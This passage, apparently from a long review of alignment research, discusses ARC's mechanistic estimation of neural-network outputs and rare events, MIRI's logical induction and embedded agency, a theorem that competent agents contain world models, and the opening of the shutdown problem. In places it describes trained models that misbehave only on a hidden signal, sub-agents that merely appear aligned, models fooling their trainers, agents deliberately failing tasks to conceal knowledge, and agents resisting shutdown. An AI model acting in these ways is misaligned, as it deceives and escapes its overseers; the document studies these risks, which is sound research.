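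In December 2026 Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported that this is false in general. They had found estimators that achieve a logarithmic speedup for several problems, including estimating the fraction of settings that satisfy a random logical formula. But in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim and proved that it works. The counterexample doesn't affect the matching sampling principle, which never required an improvement. It also doesn't rule out a guaranteed improvement smaller than logarithmic, such as a constant factor.

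### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $n$ is the network's width. Wu and colleagues set the weights at random, as developers do before training begins, and asked for the average output

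$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal N(0,I_n)}\,[M_\theta(X)],$$

where the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve.

Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of inputs through the network one layer at a time, without sampling individual inputs. A neuron in the first layer adds up the inputs with weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$. This sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2 = w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2$. After ReLU, its mean is exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$.

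Later layers are harder because ReLU has cut off half of each bell curve. But a neuron in the next layer adds up many of these numbers, and if they are only weakly related, their total is close to a bell curve again. If it has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its mean after ReLU is approximately

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point under it. The algorithm repeats the calculation until it reaches the output.

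To reduce the error, the algorithm has to track how far each distribution departs from a bell curve, which it can do using numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and all higher-order cumulants are zero for an exact bell curve. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the network's width $n$ grows.

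The basic idea dates from the 2022 paper, but the new accuracy depends on details of the method. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so rough approximations cause little error in a wide network. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the team had to separately treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When they removed this separate treatment and a related correction, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

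One run through the network takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, and sampling needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, so its total time is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches the same accuracy in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, that would be 1,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors.

The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small tolerance, with $\varepsilon^2$ shrinking at least as fast as $1/n^2$. It doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though the team believes the proof can be extended. The accuracy is also an average over random weights. In terms of the matching sampling principle, the weights are the context $c$, and there is no explanation $\pi$. So the theorem supports the idea that an estimator can compete with sampling, but it doesn't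 test whether an explanation can make up for the effects of training.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tried the algorithms on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get answers accurate enough for comparison. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

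These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in wall-clock time. The team made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware and expects more engineering to help. For now, someone who just wants the average output of a small random network may be better off running it many times.

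The results on rare events matter more for safety. The team replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a number exceeded 3, so that the average output became a small probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm kept its relative error below 30% even for probabilities around one in 570,000. Sampling is useless there because it will usually find no cases, and guessing zero would be more accurate. The algorithm still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

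This is an advantage where counting fails, but these rare events are fairly easy to estimate because they lie in the tail of a distribution that the algorithm already describes well. A trained model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular signal could be much harder to assess, because the misbehaviour might depend on a few unusual weights that a description based on random weights would miss.

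Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They took a random network of width 16 and trained another of width 8 to imitate it, applying gradient descent to the estimated error instead of the error measured on samples. The smaller network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the smaller network becomes less random as it learns. The experiment showed that such training is possible, but didn't test whether it prevents rare failures.

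### A contest that sampling could win

In June 2026 Hilton, Christiano and Wu, in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, invited people outside ARC to write an algorithm that takes a random network's weights and estimates its average output. AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, ran the competition and limited every entry to the same number of arithmetic operations, so that faster hardware wouldn't help. It allowed any method, including sampling, and encouraged entrants to use language models.

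Under the rules, a program measures each entry's error, which avoids a difficulty in the ELK contest, where ARC had to judge whether each proposal survived its counterexamples. This also means that ARC's favoured kind of method can lose in public, as it did in the first phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best entries had tended to be variations of sampling.

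The Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, much deeper than the ones on which Wu and colleagues' method had done well. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $n$ is the width, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In Phase 1, $L/n$ was $1/8$. For Phase 2 the organisers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowered $L/n$ to $1/64$, the same as in the four-layer experiment where cumulant propagation beat sampling.

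The change is reasonable in a contest meant to improve such methods, and the organisers still expected depth to be a challenge. But a win in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers chose the network's shape after seeing which kind of method lost.

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the Phase 1 entrant skye_nygaard, reported a score about 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The method runs every network on the same set of well-spaced inputs. This is a clever way to choose samples, but it doesn't help explain a particular network's behaviour. A Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gave three quarters of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and one quarter to sampling. It reported an improvement of about 25% over its baseline.

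These are the entrants' own figures for public test networks. Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd bases the final ranking on a fresh set of networks. The published methods also may not be typical of the best ones. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all with no public description.

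Phase 2 of the contest has $100,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for the algorithm that most advances ARC's research. That prize may be more informative than the ranking, because an entry can win on accuracy without being mechanistic.

### From random networks to trained ones

Winer's account from June 2026 describes how ARC hopes to use estimates to align AI. Developers would detect structure during training, as gradient descent added it to the weights, and convert it into advice for an estimator. They would combine this advice with a description of the inputs the model will face, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train it to lower that estimate. An optional step, mechanistic anomaly detection, would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons, but Winer says nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

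David Matolcsi published a critique, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, in 2025. Winer notes that it predates much of what ARC now considers central. But the gaps in Winer's own list are large enough to support a sceptical case without Matolcsi's critique.

Trained networks are the most obvious difficulty. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are too many of those to track them all. ARC compares the problem to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of gradient descent, which ARC expects to be much more difficult.

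ARC has started with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final weights. For these networks, the explanation would list the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. In 2025 ARC could finish the calculation by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for layers that were large but not enormous.

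Nobody yet knows what an explanation should look like in general. ARC's best guess is that it should be a kind of compression. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights, so in a sense the program explains all the network's structure. But running it means repeating all of the training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

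He admits that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understands, and says that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag. This is an unusually clear warning sign for a researcher to set for his own programme, although he doesn't say by when ARC should have found one.

The theorem also assumes that inputs follow a bell curve, whereas a deployed assistant receives questions about homework and relationships. You can't deduce how often people ask about each, so ARC allows an estimator to learn about the inputs from samples. Winer justifies this by arguing that gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to its trainers, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world in that way. He makes an exception for attackers who poison the data. ARC had spent very little time on the problem of real inputs, though he thinks it now consists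 of bounded technical questions.

ARC also needs a mathematical rule for scoring outputs, to define what the model should be aligned to. An estimator can work out how often an output will score badly, but only once it has been given that rule. Winer would like an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world, and that leaves harder questions to their future judgment. The rule would have to distinguish actions that make the world good from actions that persuade the user it is good, which is the problem Christiano's failure stories began with. Winer calls finding such a rule the most neglected part of the agenda and doesn't expect solutions to be testable for years.

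### Could the weights hide everything?

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that, as Winer describes it, nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code beyond what they could learn by running it. A neural network is also a program, so if someone gave you one with weights scrambled like this, you would learn no more from reading the weights than from running the network, and you would have to rely on sampling again.

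ARC replies that developers must watch the network being trained. Suppose training produced an intelligible program and then scrambled it. An observer who saw only the result would learn nothing useful, but one who had watched from the start could have recorded the program before it was scrambled. More generally, each time the model learned a fact, the explanation would include that fact too. Winer gives the example of a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but damages the ozone layer. If the model's plan relied on that knowledge, the estimate of catastrophe would too.

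This reply works if gradient descent adds structure in steps that the explaining algorithm can detect. It is less convincing if training can produce a useful but already scrambled calculation without passing through any simpler form. The "train and explain" version of the principle amounts to a conjecture that the algorithm can still explain the network as it trains, even in that case, and nobody has shown this for a realistic network. The reply also does not help with a finished model whose developers kept no record of its training.

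### What has happened to the worst case?

Christiano's original method was to reject a strategy if it failed in any plausible situation. ARC's main version of the matching sampling principle keeps some of this strictness because it covers every setting of the weights, but it requires accuracy only on average over contexts. "Train and explain" also averages over random seeds.

Requiring accuracy only on average over seeds is a fairly modest concession. If a training method usually produced deceptive models, the estimator would have to be accurate about those models to satisfy the condition. A low average error can still include a few very large errors. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the mean squared error is one in a million, the estimator could be completely wrong about one network in a million. A developer who trains only a few networks might accept that risk.

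The 2026 theorem averages over random weights, which is a much larger concession. A trained network has extremely unusual weights, and the theorem would still hold if the estimator were wrong about every trained network, as long as random weights almost never produced one. Proving an average-case result before a harder one is sensible. But the failure stories in Christiano's essay and the ELK report are about trained models, so they are neither counterexamples to the theorem nor resolved by it.

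### Easier to check, further from a strategy

Outsiders can check this work more easily than anything else ARC has produced. They can read the proof, run the public code and compare the results with sampling. The contest let them compete against the method on measured error, and one conjecture was precise enough for the counterexample of December 2026 to disprove it mathematically. The exception is what counts as "mechanistic". ARC says its opinions on this are strong enough to guide its own research, but an outsider can't use them to settle a dispute.

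However, the claim that outsiders can check is about untrained networks. An ELK counterexample was harder to judge, but it ruled out a way of training a model to report its latent knowledge. To turn the 2026 theorem into a training strategy, ARC would need to extend it to trained networks and real inputs, find explanations during training, and supply a target. Each of those problems could be harder than the one ARC has solved. The published results are therefore much better evidence that ARC can achieve the goal it set in 2025 than that achieving it will make AI safe.

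Partial progress has already produced better algorithms for a well-defined estimation problem, especially for rare events. These might eventually help with systems whose inputs can be specified exactly, such as models of board games or physical simulations. Wu and colleagues also hope for more efficient training where rare events dominate the losses. That could make AI more capable as well as safer, and Wei Dai worried about the same kind of side effect from decision theory.

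Someone training a model today can use little of this work. The algorithms don't work on trained networks, and the training demonstration gives no reason to replace ordinary gradient descent. But if ARC is right about scrambled weights, developers have a reason to keep enough of the training record to repeat the run, because the finished weights may not be enough to explain the model.

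## Logical induction and embedded agency: a theory of ideal reasoning

ARC starts with a trained network and tries to predict what it will do, while MIRI started without a network. MIRI's first research agenda described three challenges in building aligned systems. One was to design an agent that would reliably pursue some goal, whatever the goal was, and MIRI thought this challenge offered the most questions researchers could already work on. The challenge called for a theory of how to build agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers never imagined.

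### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what existing theories lack. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. AIXI describes him well. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, made of the same material, and able to alter herself. An AI running on a computer is in Emmy's position. Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulty of describing her into four overlapping problems.

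One question is how Emmy can choose an action when her choice is itself a fact about the world. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x$, and if I take the $10 I get $y$". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the $10.

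Now let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If $P$ had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of $P$ true. The second half would be true as well, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent would not take the $10. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this much about itself. Löb's theorem, with $\Box P$ meaning "$P$ is provable", is

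$$\Box(\Box P \to P)\to \Box P.$$

In words, if a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$. So $P$ has a proof, and an agent with enough time will find it and take the $5 instead of the $10. The usual formula for expected value doesn't help, because once the agent is certain to take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, and calculating the expected value of taking the $10 means dividing zero by zero.

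Emmy also has to model a world that contains her. A computer that forecasts demand on an electricity grid can't simulate every machine on the grid in full detail, because it is one of them. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and crosses off the ones that the evidence rules out. Many of the guarantees for Bayesian reasoning depend on the true world being on the list, but it is too big to be on Emmy's.

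Another problem is how a program can trust its successor. If a bookkeeping program writes a smarter replacement for itself, it can't check every decision the replacement will make. It also can't safely trust everything the replacement proves. By Löb's theorem, if a system accepts that every statement it can prove is true, then it can prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent system can't trust even its own proofs in this general way, let alone those of a more powerful system.

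The last problem is keeping an agent's parts aligned with the whole. An agent with a large goal might create a sub-agent only to make money, and the sub-agent might propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy everything else the agent cares about. Misaligned parts can also arise by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of programs may select one that runs its own search to pursue its own goal. That program will have a reason to look aligned. Gradient descent is a search of this kind, so this problem is the closest of the four to Christiano's failure stories.

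### Uncertainty about what you could work out

MIRI's best-known finished result concerns one part of the modelling problem, which is that Emmy doesn't have time to work out everything that follows from what she knows. Uncertainty about the things she hasn't yet worked out is called logical uncertainty. For example, you could calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, but until you do, a probability of about 10% seems right.

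Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of $\pi$. If $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the digit is 7. A true mathematical statement follows from any statement, so "the digit is 7" follows from $1+1=2$, and you must be at least as sure of the digit as you are that $1+1=2$. A perfect Bayesian therefore already knows every digit of $\pi$. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) notes that people have recognised this problem since at least 1950.

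A traditional argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can also make you lose for certain by knowing a theorem you haven't proved yet. By that standard, only someone who knew all of mathematics would be rational. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting how much computing the bookmaker can do.

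### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction describes a reasoner who sets prices in a market with a share for every mathematical sentence. A share in the sentence $\phi$ is worth $1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day $n$, the reasoner posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1, which is its probability for $\phi$, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. A slow, reliable prover publishes theorems, and $D_n$ is the set it has published by day $n$.

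A trader is a program that places orders based on the day and the price history. It must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day $n$ stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't make the trader switch abruptly from buying to selling.

Nobody can say for certain what a trader's shares are worth while most of the sentences remain unsettled. So Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every "world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects the theorems published so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". If $T_i$ is the trader's order on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, then the trader exploits the market when the set of values

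$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ a world consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks only a bounded amount and can gain without bound. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices the sentence "this digit of $\pi$ is even" at 0.70, for one distant digit after another, and half the digits are even. A seller receives 70 cents for each share and has to pay out $1 if the digit turns out to be even. The average gain per trade is

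$$\tfrac12(0.70)-\tfrac12(0.30)=0.20.$$

After a thousand settled trades the seller is about $200 ahead. Until the prover settles a digit, there is a world in which the sale on that digit loses money, but the seller can limit this risk by waiting for old sales to settle before making new ones. The possible loss then stays bounded while the gains keep growing, so a market that keeps charging 0.70 is not a logical inductor. A buyer could profit the same way if the price stayed at 0.30. The prices must therefore converge to 0.50.

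This argument assumes that nobody can quickly pick out a group of digits in which even digits outnumber odd ones. If every second digit were even, traders would spot the pattern and exploit a price of 0.50 too. The theorem for this case requires that the digits look random to every trader that has the market's price history and runs in polynomial time.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose that neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ has a proof, but "$\phi$ or $\psi$" does. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover publishes "$\phi$ or $\psi$", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this way of valuing shares matters because, if shares paid out only when someone proved the sentence, their prices would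 estimate whether it was provable rather than whether it was true.

### Why such a market exists

A single known trader is easy to defeat. We can adjust any list of prices by raising the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. The trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so the adjustment does too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it can't make a profit in any world.

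Continuity prevents a paradox with sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it wasn't, no price would be stable. A trader whose trades vary continuously with the price can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither, and that price is stable.

There are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, so the construction combines them into one.

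1. List all the traders, and let trader number $k$ start on day $k$.
2. For each trader and each whole-dollar budget $b$, make a copy that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than $b$.
3. Multiply that copy's orders by $2^{-k-b}$, and add up the orders of all the copies to get one large trading firm.
4. On day $n$, search for prices at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

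The firm's gains add up to less than $1 over all time. Its losses are limited too, since $\sum_{k,b} b\,2^{-k-b}=2$. Now suppose that trader $k$ gains $G$ dollars while never losing more than $b$. The firm's share of that gain is $2^{-k-b}G$, and the other copies together lose at most $2, so

$$2^{-k-b}\,G-2<1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad G<3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

Every trader's gain therefore has a ceiling, so no trader exploits the market. But the ceiling can be extremely high. With a budget of $5, trader number 10 might gain up to $98,304, and trader number 100 about $10^{32}$ dollars. If the program that detects a useful pattern comes late in the list, this argument does not rule out the market mispricing that pattern for a very long time.

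### What follows from the criterion

Researchers had been proposing properties of good reasoning about mathematics for decades, and Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of them. They designed their algorithm to have two of these properties: a computer can run it, and traders can't exploit it. Ten more turned out to follow from those two. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed.

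| Property | Who would profit if it failed |
|---|---|
| The price of each sentence settles down | A trader who buys whenever it is low and sells whenever it is high |
| In the limit, theorems cost $1 and contradictions cost nothing | A trader who keeps buying theorems, or selling contradictions, after the prover has settled them |
| In the limit, if $\phi$ and $\psi$ can't both be true, the price of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is the sum of their prices | A trader who buys whichever side is cheaper and sells the other |
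| Of the sentences priced near 80%, about 80% are true, if that frequency settles down | A trader who bets against the bias |

A logical inductor's prices can become accurate before the relevant proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the running time grows so fast that checking the $n$th output takes far longer than $n$ days. The sentence "the $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2" is still quick to write down. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor gives the $n$th sentence a price close to 1 by day $n$, long before the prover confirms it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

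Another property bears on the problem of trusting a successor. Very roughly,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \,\big|\, \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\; p.$$

If a logical inductor's probability for $\phi$ is conditioned on its later probability for $\phi$ being above 95%, the result is at least about 95%. Löb's theorem rules out blanket trust in proofs, but this kind of trust is possible because it is approximate and makes exceptions for paradoxical sentences. It covers only the reasoner's own later probabilities, so it gives a bookkeeping program no assurance about a replacement it builds with a different design or different goals.

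Some of the seventeen properties conflict. Ideally, a reasoner would become certain of a general law as it worked through all of the law's cases. No algorithm can do this and also be logically consistent in the limit. So even in pure mathematics, no reasoner can do everything one would want, and a theorist has to decide which ideals to give up.

### What the result leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day it tries possible lists of prices one by one until it finds one that works. To test a list that covers 100 sentences, it calculates what the firm's trades would be worth under all $2^{100}$ ways of labelling those sentences true or false.

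The price of a theorem approaches $1 in every logical inductor, but even with a faster algorithm, you could not compute in general how long this will take. Suppose a computable rule told you, for any sentence and any margin, the day by which the price must come within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. You could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price missed a deadline. You would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and the price of any other sentence would settle below $1 and so eventually miss a deadline. But for any theory strong enough to describe computer programs, no algorithm can decide what is a theorem, so no such rule exists.

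The result also doesn't include a decision theory. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences but doesn't choose actions or decide which sentences are worth thinking about. The agent facing the two bills needs to know what would happen if it took an action it won't take, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's handling of such questions as interesting but unclear.

Logical induction also does not include a training strategy. The construction has no network, training data or goal, so someone could have a perfect logical inductor and still not know how to give the bookkeeper the goal of keeping honest books.

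### Are real AI systems anything like this?

Daniel Dewey objected in 2017 that theories like AIXI had not proved applicable to real AI systems. The construction of logical induction partly supports him, because developers don't build models by searching through every possible list of prices. One reply was that a field should pursue several approaches. MIRI was relying on assumptions that no other group was exploring, so its work could be very valuable if those assumptions turned out to be right. That is a good reason for someone to fund a small amount of this research, but it doesn't answer Dewey's doubt about its relevance.

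In 2018 the researcher Richard Ngo questioned a more basic assumption, that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. He called this view "realism about rationality". Physicists can write an exact equation for momentum and prove things about it. Biologists need the idea of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an animal's fitness because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, since the minds of people and animals are messy, and so are neural networks.

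By 2020 Ngo preferred to state the disagreement more narrowly, as one about how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence can tell us about the AI systems we are worried about. This version is harder for defenders of logical induction to answer. The theorem does show that one part of good reasoning has a short, exact definition with many consequences, which is evidence against the idea that everything about reasoning is messy. But nearly all of those consequences hold only in the limit, and Ngo doubts that we can learn from the limit.

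One critic of his essay replied that rejecting realism about rationality would probably not change their view of MIRI's research. Others have pointed out that the research could make people less confused about agents without producing an exact theory of them. The story of the two bills may help people predict how an AI might go wrong, even if no real system will ever search for proofs about itself.

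Ngo now says he basically endorses something very close to the view he was criticising. His change of mind doesn't show that his original objection was wrong. A theorem that applies to trained systems would be a better test of the objection.

### A theorem about any competent agent

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that comes close. It shows that any sufficiently competent agent must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its architecture and however developers trained it, and it doesn't assume that the agent is rational. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's well-known argument that an intelligent agent could react to the world directly without learning a model of it.

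The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A world model is a set of good estimates of these probabilities. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, and the number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that anyone who can observe the actions the agent would take for different goals can recover estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with

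$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it chooses. Suppose you want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. You ask the robot to commit to one of two results, "it opens at most $k$ times" or "it opens more than $k$ times", by pressing the left or the right button, and then to push the door 100 times and achieve that result. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent robot will choose "more than" when $k$ is 10 and "at most" when $k$ is 60. It will switch when $k$ is around 30, which tells you the probability without your having to look inside the robot or ask it about doors.

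For a probability of 0.3, a perfect agent and a depth of 101, the bound on the error is about 0.065. If the agent is half as likely to succeed as a perfect one, the bound rises only to about 0.092. So an agent that often fails at long tasks must still have learned a good deal about its environment. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on trained agents. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as an agent learned to handle deeper goals, and they recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's standard of competence.

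This is the strongest reply so far to Dewey and Ngo, because it derives something about the internals of a messy, trained system from how well it performs. Like the stronger of the two kinds of theory that Rice and Manheim describe, it covers every system that meets its conditions. But its conclusions about those systems are much too weak to predict how they will act.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

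Like Alexei, the agent in the theorem is not modeled as part of its environment. It sees the environment's complete state and follows a deterministic policy, and the environment's probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings where the agent doesn't see everything, which removes one of the less realistic conditions.

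Richens and colleagues also assume that every state can be reached from every other. This assumption is standard, but it excludes irreversible events, such as a death or the permanent loss of control over a system, which are what people who worry about AI care about most.

Rare events are a problem even if they are reversible. For an event with a one-in-a-million probability, the error bound shrinks to the size of that probability only when the agent can handle goals about two million steps deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn unlikely transitions at all. So the theorem gives developers little reason to expect that a model has learned about such an event, or that they could find out what it had learned.

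An agent with only immediate goals need not contain a world model either. For example, an agent that presses whichever of two buttons is more likely to turn on a lamp behaves the same way whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing useful about the size of these probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind.

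The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent represents what it knows. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the conditions too. An observer could recover the environment's probabilities from the table, but the table wouldn't contain anything most people would call a model or a reasoning process.

The largest gap is that the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and that other methods derive a goal from a policy and a model, whereas theirs derives a model from a policy and a goal. An honest bookkeeper and a dishonest one could have exactly the same model of the firm's accounts. MIRI hoped to say exactly how two such agents differ, and this result doesn't help with that.

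### After MIRI

MIRI stopped putting most of its effort into this research years before it closed the programme. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on new research directions that involved much more engineering. It later turned to policy partly because it was pessimistic about alignment research. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had also become relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to hold back frontier AI development for a very long time.

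At that point MIRI still said it was supporting several technical research programmes. When it parted ways with the agent-foundations team at the end of June, Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. By August he had been out of work for over a month without finding funding. MIRI had come to believe that less time was left, which made a slow theory look much worse, though the theory had not run into a new mathematical obstacle that spring.

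Demski has kept working on the subject. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, lists him as independent and describes his recent work as modelling trust to clarify when people can justifiably trust an AI. This is close to the old problem of trusting a successor, except that the weaker agent is a person. Vanessa Kosoy runs a separate mathematical research programme on the theory of agents.

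Some of the newer results come from people who were never at MIRI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI, Hutter's own theory, when it is part of its environment. They tried to state these failures exactly and prove that they happen. They concentrated on a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the history it has to predict, instead of as inputs from outside.

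This is modest progress. Demski and Garrabrant described their work as an informal survey of obstacles, and a critic could reasonably have asked whether the obstacles were real. Wyeth and Hutter proved some of them as theorems. But proving that AIXI fails in Emmy's position doesn't provide a theory that would succeed there.

### Exact results, distant uses

Outsiders can check the individual results as they would any other mathematics. A harder problem was that nobody knew in advance what would count as a solution to logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues handled this sensibly by comparing their algorithm with a list of properties, many of which philosophers and statisticians had proposed long before MIRI existed, and saying which ones it lacked. They chose the list themselves, but even a reader who would have chosen differently can see that a single criterion implies ten other properties.

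Progress toward the theory as a whole is much harder to check. Logical uncertainty is one part of one of the four problems, and the problem of how an agent should reason about choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill is still unsolved. ARC's critics can at least ask whether a given strategy has a known failure story. Embedded agency has no similar test for how much work remains, so an outsider can't tell whether logical induction was a tenth of the way there or a thousandth.

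Even if nobody ever completes the theory, logical induction will still be useful to people who study reasoning with limited computation. It gives them an exact standard and proofs about what is possible, including the proof that a reasoner can trust its future self without contradiction. ARC's estimators also estimate the results of calculations that nobody has finished, though they have to compete with sampling on speed. The list of four problems also helps researchers notice when a proposal implicitly assumes that the AI is outside the world it acts on.

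None of this work gives developers a way to train models differently, though the world-model theorem comes closest. A developer who trains an agent to complete many long tasks should assume that it has learned how the common parts of its environment work, including any routine monitoring that affects those tasks. The developer could also use either-or goals to measure what an agent has learned about a small simulated environment, but this works only if the agent tries to achieve the goals it is given. An agent that deliberately failed at some of them would no longer meet the theorem's conditions, and the developer could misjudge what it knew.

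## The shutdown problem: what an ideal agent that accepts correction would want

Logical inductors have no goals, and the world-model theorem takes an agent's goals as given. Researchers at MIRI also worked on goals directly. They started from the obvious remedy for a misbehaving machine, switching it off, which a capable agent might have reasons to prevent. The shutdown problem is to find preferences that would lead such an agent to leave its off switch alone and still do useful work.

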